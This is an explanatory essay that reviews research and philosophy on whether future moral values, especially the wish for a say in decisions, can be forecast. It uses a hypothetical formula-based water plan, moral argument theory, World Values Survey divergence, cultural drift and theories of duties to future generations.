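*d* × *s* × *q* × (*l* − *c*)

where *d* is the chance of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion, *s* is the chance that it changes a conservative's mind, *q* is the proportion of liberals in the population, and *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who already hold the advantaged opinion. Conservatives therefore keep moving as long as they are behind liberals. If both groups start level, the model never produces a reversal, and it settles only when everyone agrees.

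To measure argument advantage, researchers show people a moral question and a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants tick the arguments that support their own answer, and then those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) used four individualising kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant thinks two of the four support "yes" and one supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The average over all participants is the opinion's score, which can range from −1 to 1. Liberals and conservatives produce very similar scores (a correlation of 0.92), so the measure doesn't just record which side people are on.

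Strimling, Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Eriksson published the first large test in 2019, using General Social Survey data gathered in the United States since 1972. They scored 74 moral issues. Souza reports that the position more popular among liberals had the argument advantage on 64 of them, and that public opinion moved towards the liberal position on 58. Differences in argument advantage explained half of the variation in how opinion changed. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling contrasts same-sex marriage, which gained support quickly, with euthanasia and bans on pornography, where both sides have strong arguments and opinion moves slowly.

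### Tests in other countries

Later studies found the same pattern in Britain, with 108 opinions, and in Brazil, where Souza tested it on 24. She chose Brazil because it is poorer and more religious than the countries in the earlier tests. She argues that economic development may increase the number of liberals in a population, but in this theory their number affects only how fast opinions change, and the direction is the same everywhere.

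The 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues covers 33 issues in 94 societies, using international opinion surveys that began in the 1980s. The researchers measured argument advantage by asking 965 people in Greece and the United States, whose scores agreed almost perfectly. In a preregistered analysis, argument advantage correlated with the global change in opinion at 0.87 across ten issues from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The correlation was 0.54 across fifteen issues from another survey programme, and 0.63 across all 33 issues with all the available data. An advantage in binding arguments was associated with falling support (a correlation of −0.65). Opinion also changed faster in societies where people relied more on individualising arguments.

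These are large correlations for opinion research, but some of the 33 issues overlap. Homosexuality, premarital sex and extramarital sex each appear twice, and abortion appears three times. The researchers also measured argument advantage after most of the change had already happened. People may have learned to see same-sex marriage as a matter of fairness because the campaign for it succeeded. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson avoided this problem in a 2022 forecast of American opinion, which they published before the new survey results came out. They predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of items.

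Some evidence supports the mechanism itself. In American surveys, Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who discuss politics more often are more likely to hold advantaged opinions, especially where the advantage is large. Among conservatives, the frequency of discussion made little difference, which the model also predicts. Earlier experiments in which people read moral arguments gave mixed results. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports another such experiment, with 375 people and nine issues. Strimling concludes in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* that arguments about care and fairness can move both groups, while arguments that are more conservative mostly persuade conservatives.

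A few of the 33 issues in the global study concern process or equal standing, though none is about having a say in government. The table compares those few with homosexuality, the issue with the largest advantage. It gives the percentage change per decade in the odds that a person holds the opinion, converted from the study's estimates, which use all available data.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
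|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +90% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −21% |
| People should be allowed to organise protest marches | 0.39 | +15% |
| People should be allowed to organise protest meetings | 0.38 | +7% |
| Convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one | 0.31 | −6% |
| Workers should follow instructions they do not fully agree with | −0.32 | 0% |

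Support for protest grew as the theory predicts, though slowly. Contrary to the theory, deference at work did not decline, and concern about convicting the innocent fell slightly instead of growing. Strimling and colleagues count immigrants' rights as a clear failure of the theory. They suggest that growing migration made people worry about its social and economic effects, which a theory of fixed moral arguments cannot take into account. The theory fits opinions on sexual morality much better than those most closely related to fair process.

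Nobody seems to have measured the argument advantage of a vote on water. Supporters of a vote could say that the plan restricts freedom and denies people a right, and defenders of the formula could reply that it treats everyone alike and prevents harmful shortages. All four arguments are individualising. The issue may therefore be more like euthanasia than same-sex marriage, in which case the theory predicts slow change and is little help in forecasting where opinion will be in a century.

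### Whether countries are converging

If security or persuasive arguments push values in one direction everywhere, one might expect countries to become more alike. Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) is the main test of this, using the World Values Survey. Inglehart founded the survey in 1981, and it interviews a new representative sample in each country roughly every five years. The paper's data cover 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, including every country with at least two rounds of interviews.

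Jackson and Medvedev selected 40 questions about values that the survey had asked in all seven rounds. For each question, they measured how widely countries' average answers were spread. A growing spread means that countries are diverging. They found divergence on 27 of the 40 questions, and it was strongest on those most closely tied to emancipative values (a correlation of 0.54). Divergence was not significantly related to how closely a question was tied to secular as opposed to religious values.

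Answers diverged most on the seven questions about homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. Between the first round and the last, the spread grew by 141% for acceptance of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more emancipative, while those in Asia and Africa stayed roughly flat.

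Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the survey's first round in each country and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Changes in which countries took part do not seem to explain the result. Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence among the 18 countries that had taken part in at least five rounds. In a fixed group of 33 countries, they found that values were more spread out in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no significant further increase in the 2010s. They conclude only that divergence has gradually slowed.

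In the same study, wealth predicted how far a country's values were from the global median, but inequality, globalisation, political rights and distance from the equator did not. Richer countries were more distinctive within Europe, but there was no significant relationship within Asia or Africa. Countries also came to resemble their neighbours more. The association between being close together and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last.

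These results are strong evidence against the idea that every country adopts emancipative values as it grows richer. Many Asian countries became much richer during these four decades, yet the continent's average barely moved on the questions where the theory predicts the most change. The results are still consistent with a conditional version of the theory, in which security promotes emancipative values in some cultural and political settings but not in others. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that long-standing Western ideas about individual rights may explain the difference, and that growing power may have led other countries to reaffirm their own traditions. They add that more research is needed to establish whether wealth causes values to change at all.

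The conditional version is more plausible but less useful to a forecaster, who has to know both whether the region in the water plan will be rich in 2126 and whether it will be the kind of society in which wealth has this effect. The second answer may be different for a region in Australia than for one in Pakistan.

### The modernisation theorists' reply

Modernisation theorists can answer that they never predicted uniformity. In the revised theory that Inglehart and Welzel (2011) defend, development pushes values in a common direction, but a country's religious and political history affects where it starts and how far it moves. Commenting in *Welzel and critics* (2012), Eduard Bomhoff and Mary Gu confirmed a shift towards tolerance, trust and post-materialism in many countries, but argued that East Asia was an exception.

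Countries would also diverge for a time if they followed the same path but started at different times. Suppose that acceptance of divorce rises from 10% to 90% in two countries, but starts rising thirty years later in one of them. The gap between them grows and then closes as the second country catches up. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) describes this pattern within countries, where liberals move first and conservatives follow. Since the 2025 study found faster change in societies that rely more on individualising arguments, moral argument theory also predicts temporary divergence between countries.

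One of Jackson and Medvedev's own examples can be read this way. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong was about $25,000 in 2000 and had doubled in both by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them widened by half, but acceptance also rose by about half in each place.

The reply is harder to apply to Pakistan, where people came to value obedience in children more than before, or to the flat averages across Asia and Africa. Both are consistent with a delayed start, but also with the predicted change never starting. The slowdown in divergence could mean that the later countries are beginning to catch up, or only that the early ones have little room left to change. The reply would be much stronger if averages in Asia and Africa began to rise.

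Another answer adds politics to the theory. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) uses European surveys from 1990 to 2014 to show that values diverged along a new geopolitical division, which had replaced the Iron Curtain. The two sides differed most clearly in emancipative values. The paper links this divergence to rival supranational identities, so that accepting or rejecting these values becomes part of belonging to one camp. This is a reasonable explanation of Europe's recent history, but it means that forecasting values in 2126 would also require forecasting alliances.

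### Recent evidence of reversal

Newer worldwide data are still arriving. The eighth round of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and was due to finish in 2026. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* started in December 2025, and a British round of the worldwide survey has funding for 2026, according to the Policy Institute at King's. In an early result from Greece, the research organisation diaNEOsis reports that people were more interested in politics in 2025 than in the previous round. This fits the prediction that people will want to take part more, though anger or fear can also increase interest in politics.

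Other polls show opinion in rich countries moving back on some of the issues where it had changed fastest. According to ZENIT's *Here's what the new 2026 Gallup study says about the decline* (2026), 65% of Americans support legal same-sex marriage, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) also reports a dip since 2022, though a majority remains in favour. The German news report *Umfrage* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll of 19,019 people in 26 countries, which found 66% support for marriage or other legal recognition for same-sex couples, down eight points from 2021.

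The American decline extends beyond gay rights. Christianity Daily's *Americans Becoming More Conservative on Sexual Ethics and Social Issues, Gallup Finds* reports that moral acceptance of having children outside marriage fell from 67% to 58% in a year, and acceptance of birth control from 90% to 83%. Acceptance of the death penalty also fell, from 56% to 52%, which continues a long-term liberal trend. Respondents may have become more willing to call things wrong in general, not simply more conservative. Gallup interviewed only 1,001 people, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

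Defenders of predictable change can fairly say that a few years of data prove little. Support for same-sex marriage is still more than twice its 1996 level of 27%. The scarcity hypothesis also allows for temporary setbacks when people feel less secure. However, ZENIT reports that support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while support among Democrats remained largely unchanged and is now 87%. Insecurity does not easily explain this difference, since supporters of both parties live in the same economy.

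The pattern is just as hard to explain with moral argument theory, which predicts that conservatives gradually follow liberals. The arguments for same-sex marriage have presumably not become much weaker since 2022, so something outside the model must have moved Republicans and outweighed the effect of the arguments for several years. It may have been signals from party leaders or the dispute over gender transition. Strimling and his co-authors expect such influences to fade while the effect of the arguments persists. It is too early to tell whether that will happen here.

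### What would have to continue

Modernisation theory and moral argument theory both support a forecast for 2126 only if the causes of past change continue to operate and have the same effects. For modernisation theory, this means that children born from the 2030s onwards must grow up secure, in societies where security leads people to value choice and having a say. A century of war, climate damage or economic decline could undermine that security, and Jackson and Medvedev's results show that security may not always have that effect.

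Moral argument theory depends on people continuing to find arguments about harm, fairness and liberty persuasive, and to connect them with the same opinions. The researchers have evidence that both patterns have been fairly stable, but the global data cover about forty years, and the forecast would have to cover a hundred. Sceptics go further and argue that the trends of those decades were accidents of history.

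The theory also requires that people be free to argue and have some reason to. Souza limits its predictions to countries with freedom of speech, and Strimling says in *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective* (Nautilus) that good arguments change opinion on a question only if people are discussing it. The water plan could reduce such discussion without any censorship. If a formula settles every allocation and no resident can alter it, people will have few occasions to ask who ought to decide.

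## The view that distant values cannot be read from present ones

As Danaher complains, researchers who study long-term risk tend to assume that values will hardly change. He thinks even believers in eternal moral truths should expect values to change, because people's awareness of those truths has changed before.

Sceptics about projection go further. They doubt that today's concern for fair process will last, and also that it will follow a known trend. If they are right, we can learn very little about the people of 2126 from a survey about the water plan.

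### Mapping values instead of forecasting them

Danaher does not offer a forecast of his own. He cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that human history happens only once and that people react to predictions about themselves. Researchers may be able to rule out some futures, but they cannot narrow the rest down to one. Danaher's alternative, which he calls axiological futurism, is to map the values that societies could come to hold and the routes that might lead there. (An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad.)

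Each point on the map is a complete set of values. It specifies what is good or bad, whose good counts, how the goods rank, and whether people should maximise a good or simply protect it. A researcher draws part of the map by looking for the dimensions along which accounts of a value differ. Theories of equality, for instance, can give high or low importance to equal opportunity and, separately, to equal outcomes, which makes four combinations.

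A map for the water plan could show whether residents care about having a say and whether they care about a secure supply. Residents who cared only about having a say would object to the plan, and those who cared only about supply would accept it. For residents who cared about both, the response would depend on which they put first. With ten yes-or-no questions instead of two, the map would have 1,024 regions. Danaher suggests using computers for larger maps, since people have trouble picturing more than three dimensions.

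In his account, a society's values can change in three ways. The table gives one of his historical examples of each, with a possible equivalent in 2126.

| Change | Historical example | Possible equivalent in 2126 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or dropping a value | Sex before marriage no longer counts as bad in many industrial societies | Residents no longer see who allocates water as a moral matter |
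| Widening or narrowing the circle of those who count | The end of slavery widened it, and fascism narrowed it | Residents want a say for people downstream, or deny one to newcomers |
| Changing the ranking | Women gained the vote, which on one reading raised their moral rank | Residents still value a say but put a secure supply first |

Danaher attributes such changes to new ideas and new material conditions, which usually affect each other. He adapts one possible explanation from the historian Ian Morris, who argues that a society's values depend on how it captures energy. Foragers had to share food and were fairly egalitarian. Farming societies depended on manual labour, often by slaves, and came to justify hierarchy. Societies that burn fossil fuels favour political equality again.

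Danaher replaces energy with intelligence, meaning the capacity to solve problems. He places societies in a triangle whose corners stand for reliance on individual, collective and artificial intelligence. Societies that rely on individual intelligence prize self-determination, and those that rely on collective intelligence prize solidarity. In societies that rely on artificial intelligence, people at best benefit from the solutions machines produce, and they come to value leisure, play and abundance.

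The water plan would move its residents partway towards the artificial corner, because a formula would make the decisions for them. Residents there could gradually lose the wish for a say, even if no one argued against it. Danaher admits that his model is too simple and assumes a single technological cause. The model also gives no probabilities, so a government could not use it to estimate how many residents would object.

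### Which possibilities are realistic

A map of every conceivable set of values would include societies that nobody needs to plan for, such as Danaher's example of one that values only the pleasure of scratching one's knees. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) proposes a test for excluding such cases. A possibility is realistic if existing knowledge does not rule it out and something positively supports it, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching society fails this test because nothing supports it, even if existing knowledge does not strictly rule it out.

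Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on philosophers' existing lists of goods. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the late twentieth century. In England, birth outside marriage was a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century and now arguably has no moral significance.

The question of who allocates water could lose its moral significance in the same way. The mechanism would be that people who never take part in a decision stop thinking of it as theirs to make. A rough precedent is the Athenian practice of filling offices by lot, which democrats there thought important and few modern voters miss. But the opposite future, in which residents want a say more than people do now, passes Hopster's test just as easily. The scarcity hypothesis supplies a mechanism, and the campaigns for women's suffrage are a precedent. The test therefore excludes absurd futures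 but does not help a government choose between these two.

Hopster also draws a lesson from climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called an overturning of the Atlantic gulf stream this century highly unlikely. He thinks it probably still counts as a realistic possibility by his test, and that it carries a serious risk because it would set off many other harmful effects. He considers value change even harder to predict than climate change because it depends more on historical accident. He advises looking for the realistic changes that would cause the most harm and keeping designs adaptable, which is almost the reverse of adopting a formula that no resident can alter.

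### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that societies have lost the process that once kept their values useful. He treats culture as a form of natural selection, in which people copy one another's behaviour and groups with harmful customs shrink or disappear. Selection still works for practices that people can vary individually, such as how they run a business. But norms about marriage or government have to be shared by a whole society, so selection can improve them only if there are many different societies and bad norms have serious consequences.

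In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson names four conditions that determine whether selection can keep up, and compares those conditions in 1700 with those today.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of about 1,000 people | One or two hundred national cultures, whose elites share a single culture |
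| Selection | Frequent war, famine and disease | Cultures rarely die out, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Change in surroundings | World population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
| Change from within | People tried to keep their customs | People admire activists who change them |

Hanson concludes that shared norms now change in no consistent direction. In *Culture-Oriented History* he describes the outcome of contests between rival movements as fairly random. If he is right, the success of past campaigns for votes and hearings is little guide to whether future ones will succeed.

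*Abstraction Worsens Drift* also challenges the idea that a general concern for fairness is safer to project into the future than a specific conception of it. It argues that abstract values are more likely to drift because people infer them, with errors, from examples. The errors may cancel out if people learn from many different examples, but whole societies often learn from the same few films, songs and historical events. However, the argument applies only to what people learn from their culture. The experiments in which young children flipped a coin instead of favouring one stranger suggest that concern for impartiality may have other sources too, although by that age the children had already learned a great deal from adults.

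Hanson is only partly a sceptic, because he thinks some drift is predictable. In *Our Big Oops* he suggests that people are returning to the habits of foragers now that the pressures of farming life have eased. This would bring more leisure, travel and democracy, and less religion and war. So for the near future, he and modernisation theorists expect much the same demand for a say in decisions.

Over several centuries, though, he expects insular religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to replace today's dominant culture. He says their numbers double every twenty years, which would multiply them by 32 in one century and by about 1,000 in two. They are so few now that they would still be a minority of humanity in 2126, though they could be a majority in the region the water plan covers.

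The growing gap between countries' values in the World Values Survey counts against the claim that the world has one dominant culture. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson calls the finding mildly good news because the rest of the world has not followed the rich West, but he still considers diversity far too low. He argues that elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. The survey results he discusses cover whole populations, so they cannot confirm his claims about elites.

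Western countries moved together, whereas random drift would probably have scattered countries in all directions. The Western trend therefore fits the predictable part of Hanson's theory better than it fits random drift.

Critics have mostly attacked Hanson's forecast. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, his interviewer accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but distrusts population projections one or two hundred years ahead while technology is changing quickly. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* adds that the Amish may change as they multiply and could produce liberal offshoots. Both objections make it less likely that Hanson knows what will replace present values, but they do not show that present values will last. They make future values even harder to forecast.

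The original post raises a different problem, which is that drift seems bad only to people who hold the values that would disappear. Hanson agrees in the comments that he is appealing to people who value their own culture. Residents of 2126 who no longer wanted a say might not regret the change.

### Whether present agreement would last

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether most people in a future with far more advanced technology would reach the correct moral view and act on it. They doubt it, partly because they think present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement. Their reasons apply to process preferences too.

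Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any aim, so people with very different outlooks value them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better healthcare. But once technology lets them pursue their aims directly, the first may favour uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second may consider almost worthless.

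People may also want a say for different reasons. Suppose one resident wants a vote to keep her bills down, another wants one so that officials will treat him as an equal, and a third wants one because she values sharing in the running of the place where she lives for its own sake. All three would give a pollster the same answer. After decades of low bills under the formula, the first would have little use for a vote, and the second might be satisfied with a courteous hearing. Only the third would have the same reason to object as before.

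The instrumental and relational accounts of fair process both treat having a say as a means to something else, so both are consistent with this loss of interest. The experiment on decision rights suggests that some people also value control for its own sake.

People can want something only as a means and still want it for a very long time. Most people want money for what it buys, and they have wanted it for millennia. People would lose their reason to want a say in decisions only if they could get everything it secures more reliably in some other way. A resident who fears that officials might tamper with the formula still has a reason to want a vote.

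Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves expect people to keep pursuing many goods as means to other ends, though in smaller amounts. In their example, someone who wants books in order to be well read buys far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Similarly, people who want a say only as a safeguard might settle for the right to reopen the formula in an emergency.

People also have practical reasons to share the moral views of those around them, or at least to appear to, since dissenters can lose goodwill and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the Mormon Church, which renounced polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a revelation. They also note that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic. Some of the 70% who object to the water plan may do so because they think respectable people believe in voting. In a different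 society, they might defend the formula.

But conformity is a weaker explanation when people give something up, as participants in the decision-rights experiment did when they accepted a worse gamble to keep control. The Mormon example also shows that views can outlast the pressure that produced them, since most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If today's respondents want a vote partly because others do, their grandchildren may still want one after that pressure is gone.

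Forethought also argues that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so values that are close together now may end up far apart. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in directions that differ by ten degrees will be only about 1.7 metres apart after walking ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. If they wander at random instead, the typical gap still grows, but only with the square root of the number of steps.

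Two people who object to the water plan today may understand fairness slightly differently, one as equal influence and the other as equal treatment. After much more reflection, the first might demand a vote on every allocation, while the second might decide that an impartial formula is fairer than any vote.

The comparison with walkers works only if nothing draws people back together. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that better information could settle some disputes, such as when people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Moral argument theory also predicts agreement where one side has clearly better arguments, but both sides have good arguments about the water plan. Better advice might not produce agreement either, because people may choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note politicians do.

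### Whether liberal values spread by accident

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the spread of liberal values over the last few centuries may not show where values are heading, because it may have been an accident. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. Alternatively, liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case they could weaken once machines do the work and human labour has no economic value.

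One explanation is that people want a say because the states that won the major conflicts of the twentieth century held elections and encouraged others to do so. The economic explanation is that people gained a say, and came to expect it, because governments and employers depended on their skills and cooperation. If so, the wish could fade in a region where the water system and everything else ran without people's work.

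Only the explanation by accident supports thorough scepticism about predicting values. If the economy shapes values, anyone who can predict the economy can predict something about values, as modernisation theorists claim. Nobody can rerun history to see which explanation is right. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that anyone who appeals to moral convergence needs a genuine history of morality. People who call the convergence an accident need one too.

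Historical accident explains some preferences about process more plausibly than others. Germany and Japan became democracies after losing a war, so people there expect a vote in good part because of who won. But students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong, which have very different political histories, used similar signs to judge whether a process was fair. This is some evidence that concern for neutral and respectful treatment is not a historical accident.

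Moorhouse and MacAskill also concede more to their opponents than they need to when they accept that values seem to be converging on liberal ones. *Worldwide divergence of values* found countries moving apart on the questions most closely tied to liberal values, which makes the case for expecting more convergence even weaker.

### Predicting values in outline

One reply to the sceptics is that the broad outline of future values can be predictable even when the details are not. A forecaster can say that next January in London will be colder than July without knowing whether it will rain on a given day. Danaher himself cites psychological theories that would limit how far human morality can vary. According to one, all moral systems are built from solutions to seven basic problems of cooperation. Hanson also says in his interview that he can predict what is going wrong with culture at one level,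 though it is harder to say what this means at others.

The reply succeeds against the claim that the people of 2126 might value anything at all, but the outline it gives is too general for the government to predict whether those people will accept a fixed formula.

Forethought's standard of agreement is also much stricter than the water plan requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that small moral differences could deprive the future of most of its potential value, so they ask whether people would converge on almost exactly the right view. The prediction about 2126 requires only that a majority want a say, and nine in ten people could want one even if their moral views fell well short of that convergence.

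Readers raised other objections in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse answered questions about the essay's series. One reader argued that there are so many ideas about life after advanced AI that researchers should prepare for many possible futures, but that Forethought seemed to have one in mind. Moorhouse replied that people unsure who will win an election do not conclude that everyone will win. Likewise, not knowing which values will prevail in 2126 is no reason to think that people will disagree about them or that those values will differ from today's. He conceded that Forethought's shared assumptions might influence its research without enough scrutiny, but said that researchers have to start from some assumptions to make progress.

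Another reader questioned the series' comparison of the best future to a small island that humanity is trying to reach. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity will probably miss the island, the reader proposed improving the ship so that it reliably moves into better waters. Under this proposal, the water plan's designers would worry less about what residents will value and more about whether residents can correct mistakes. The proposal still requires a way to tell which futures are better, and people in 2126 may judge that differently.

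### Centuries, millennia and altered minds

The sceptical arguments are weaker for the next hundred years than for the next several thousand. Without deliberate changes to human biology, the people of 2126 will have much the same basic needs as people today. Historical accidents could easily change whether they expect decisions to be made by vote, hearing or formula, but would be less likely to stop them caring whether an official was biased against them.

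Over millennia, even the ideas that people use to describe their concerns can disappear. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. He could hardly have formed a view on it, let alone predicted anyone else's. He might well have understood a complaint about a biased judge, though, so some concerns may be understandable even across 4,500 years.

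Changes to bodies and minds could also make future values harder to predict from present ones, because they could remove the needs that the lasting-trait view relies on. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that some people may stay basically human while others enhance themselves biologically or upload their minds to computers and then modify them. A being that did not depend on any group would have less reason to look for signs of its standing in one, and if a being could edit its own wishes, it might remove the wish for a say if that wish proved inconvenient.

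Such changes need not take millennia. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* predicts that innovation will dramatically transform human nature and society within the next fifty years. If that happens, experiments on today's children and adults may be a poor guide to the values of people in 2126, only a century from now.

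## The view that duties to future people do not depend on forecasting their values

Some philosophers argue that people today have duties to later people, whatever those people turn out to value, because enough is known about what they will need. They are replying to other philosophers, who have argued for something close to the conclusion that the present generation can ignore later people if it cannot know their values. If the sceptics are right, the government behind the water plan cannot know what the people of 2126 will value. It might take this as a reason to ignore them, since it is hard to owe people a benefit without knowing what they would consider a benefit.

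### Golding's moral community

The philosopher Martin Golding made the best-known argument of the first kind in a 1972 paper, "Obligations to Future Generations". He accepted that future people have presumptive rights, but held that whether someone's claim entitles him to anything depends "on whether he is a member of my moral community" (quoted in Huang 1997, *A Preliminary Report on the Idea of Justice between Generations*). People cannot make a contract or exchange benefits with those who will live a century later, but Golding thought the two groups could still belong to one community if they shared a social ideal, meaning a broadly similar idea of the good life.

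His argument has roughly these steps.

1. People today have a duty to promote the good of others only if those others belong to their moral community.
2. Distant people belong to it only if they share its social ideal, so that what people today consider good would also be good for them.
3. People today do not know how distant people will live or what those people should want.
4. So people today cannot tell whether they have such a duty to distant people, and they may owe them little.

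Golding does not treat distance in time as important in itself. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, notes that arguments from community favour nearer generations only because they are likely to have more in common with the living. (Lloyd defends the stronger view that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, which almost all philosophers reject.)

Critics have mostly attacked step 2, which makes duties depend on a forecast of values. According to Forrester (2016), in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy*, the British political philosopher Brian Barry objected that it excludes people merely for living in ways that others do not expect or approve of. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, thought it led to an odd kind of relativism. If two towns shared a river in 2126 and only one of them kept today's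 ideals, the government might have a duty to maintain that town's reservoir but not the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that the living can influence what later people desire, so the government could also reduce its duties by shaping their tastes.

The political theorist Avner de-Shalit (1998), in *Future generations, obligations to*, still considers community perhaps the most plausible basis for these duties, but his version requires less agreement. Partridge (2001), in *Future Generations*, explains it using the United States Constitution, which Americans have disputed and amended since 1787 while still treating it as the framework for their disputes. Generations can belong to one community as long as they share such a framework. The framework also changes and will eventually be too different to connect them, though probably not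 within a century. But the water plan gives residents nothing to interpret or amend, so it would do little to sustain such a community.

In *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (1992), the economist Richard Howarth avoids the question of shared values by starting with today's children. Adults owe them good conditions of life, and those children will owe the same to their own children, and so on indefinitely. If adults leave too little, they wrong their own children, who will then be unable to meet their duty and still live well themselves. Each generation needs to know only what the next one needs.

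Howarth's argument is also a reply to the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A century-long policy affects who has children with whom, and therefore who exists. If some residents of 2126 would not have existed without the water plan, and their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that it made them worse off. Today's children can make that complaint because they already exist. Parfit himself answered that an act can be wrong even if it makes no particular person worse off.

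### What people need whatever they value

Barry agreed that people know less about the future the further ahead they look, but he denied that this excuses them from considering it. Nobody knows exactly what tastes people will have in several centuries, but they are unlikely to want skin cancer, eroded soil or flooded lowlands. According to Huang, Barry concluded that people who have some idea how their actions will affect future people's interests cannot be right to disregard those interests completely. So step 3 of Golding's argument is true of tastes but largely false of basic interests.

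Partridge (1981), in *What Do We Owe Posterity?*, argues that future people will need cropland and watersheds whatever music they like. He adds a common reply from defenders of these duties, that people do not know the tastes of most living strangers either, but still have no right to endanger them.

The water plan does very well by this standard, since it guarantees clean water and no shortages. Barry later proposed a more demanding standard, under which it is unjust for the living to narrow the overall range of opportunities open to their successors. If they close off some opportunities, they should create others to compensate, even at some sacrifice to themselves.

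Barry supported this with a hypothetical contract in which people from every generation choose principles together, without knowing which generation is theirs. Forrester explains that they would choose a principle that leaves the future open, since any of them might live in it. Someone who might live in 2126 would have little reason to let the people of 2026 settle her water supply for good. The argument is weak on compensation, because the government could argue that low bills make up for the residents' lost say. Whether they do depends on how much the residents will value a say, so Barry's argument would need the forecast he hoped to do without.

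Rawls gave a longer list of things that people want whatever else they want, which he called primary goods. It includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. These goods are useful to people with very different aims, such as founding a monastery or running a casino.

Rawls covered later generations with a separate principle of just savings, rather than simply extending his principles for sharing these goods. It requires each generation to preserve the gains of culture, keep just institutions intact and put aside a suitable amount of capital. The second requirement covers a say in decisions, because Rawls counted the vote among the basic liberties that just institutions protect. If today's residents can vote for the people who run their water supply, replacing those elections with an unalterable formula arguably violates this requirement.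 However, Forrester points out that Rawls gave the parties to his contract a motive to save by assuming that they care about their descendants, a concern that extends only two or three generations ahead. The people of 2126 are beyond that range, at about four generations away.

The economist Robert Solow argued that not knowing what later people will want is a reason to leave them a general capacity instead of particular goods. In *An Almost Practical Step toward Sustainability*, from the magazine *Resources*, he says sustainability has to mean preserving productive capacity for the indefinite future. A society can then use up a nonrenewable resource such as oil if it replaces what it uses with something else, such as machines or knowledge.

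Solow's rule works only to the extent that one thing can replace another. Gollier (2017), in *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability*, shows that uncertainty about whether other goods can replace natural assets makes those assets more valuable. The same may be true of having a say in decisions. If nobody knows whether courteous officials and low bills could make up for losing that say, the government has a reason to be slower to remove it.

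### Whether a say belongs on the list

Suppose the plan's designers assume later residents will want cheap water above all, but the people of 2126 would pay more to keep the river full, perhaps because they have come to regard it as sacred. If they have a say, they can change the formula. Otherwise they have to live with a mistake made by designers who died before they were born. Having a say is therefore useful to anyone whose values the designers might misjudge, even people who find meetings and votes tedious.

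This argument starts from the sceptics' own view that there is plenty of scope for unforeseen values, and it does not depend on concern for fair process being a lasting human trait. The less the government knows about the residents of 2126, the more likely it is to make mistakes, and the more use those residents will have for a way to correct its mistakes. Forrester makes the related point that political institutions can outlast individuals and deal with the concerns of whatever population arises.

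But the argument supports any reliable means of correction, not only a vote. Officials could survey the residents each year and adjust the formula accordingly. The residents would then need a vote mainly to protect themselves against officials who misread or ignored their answers.

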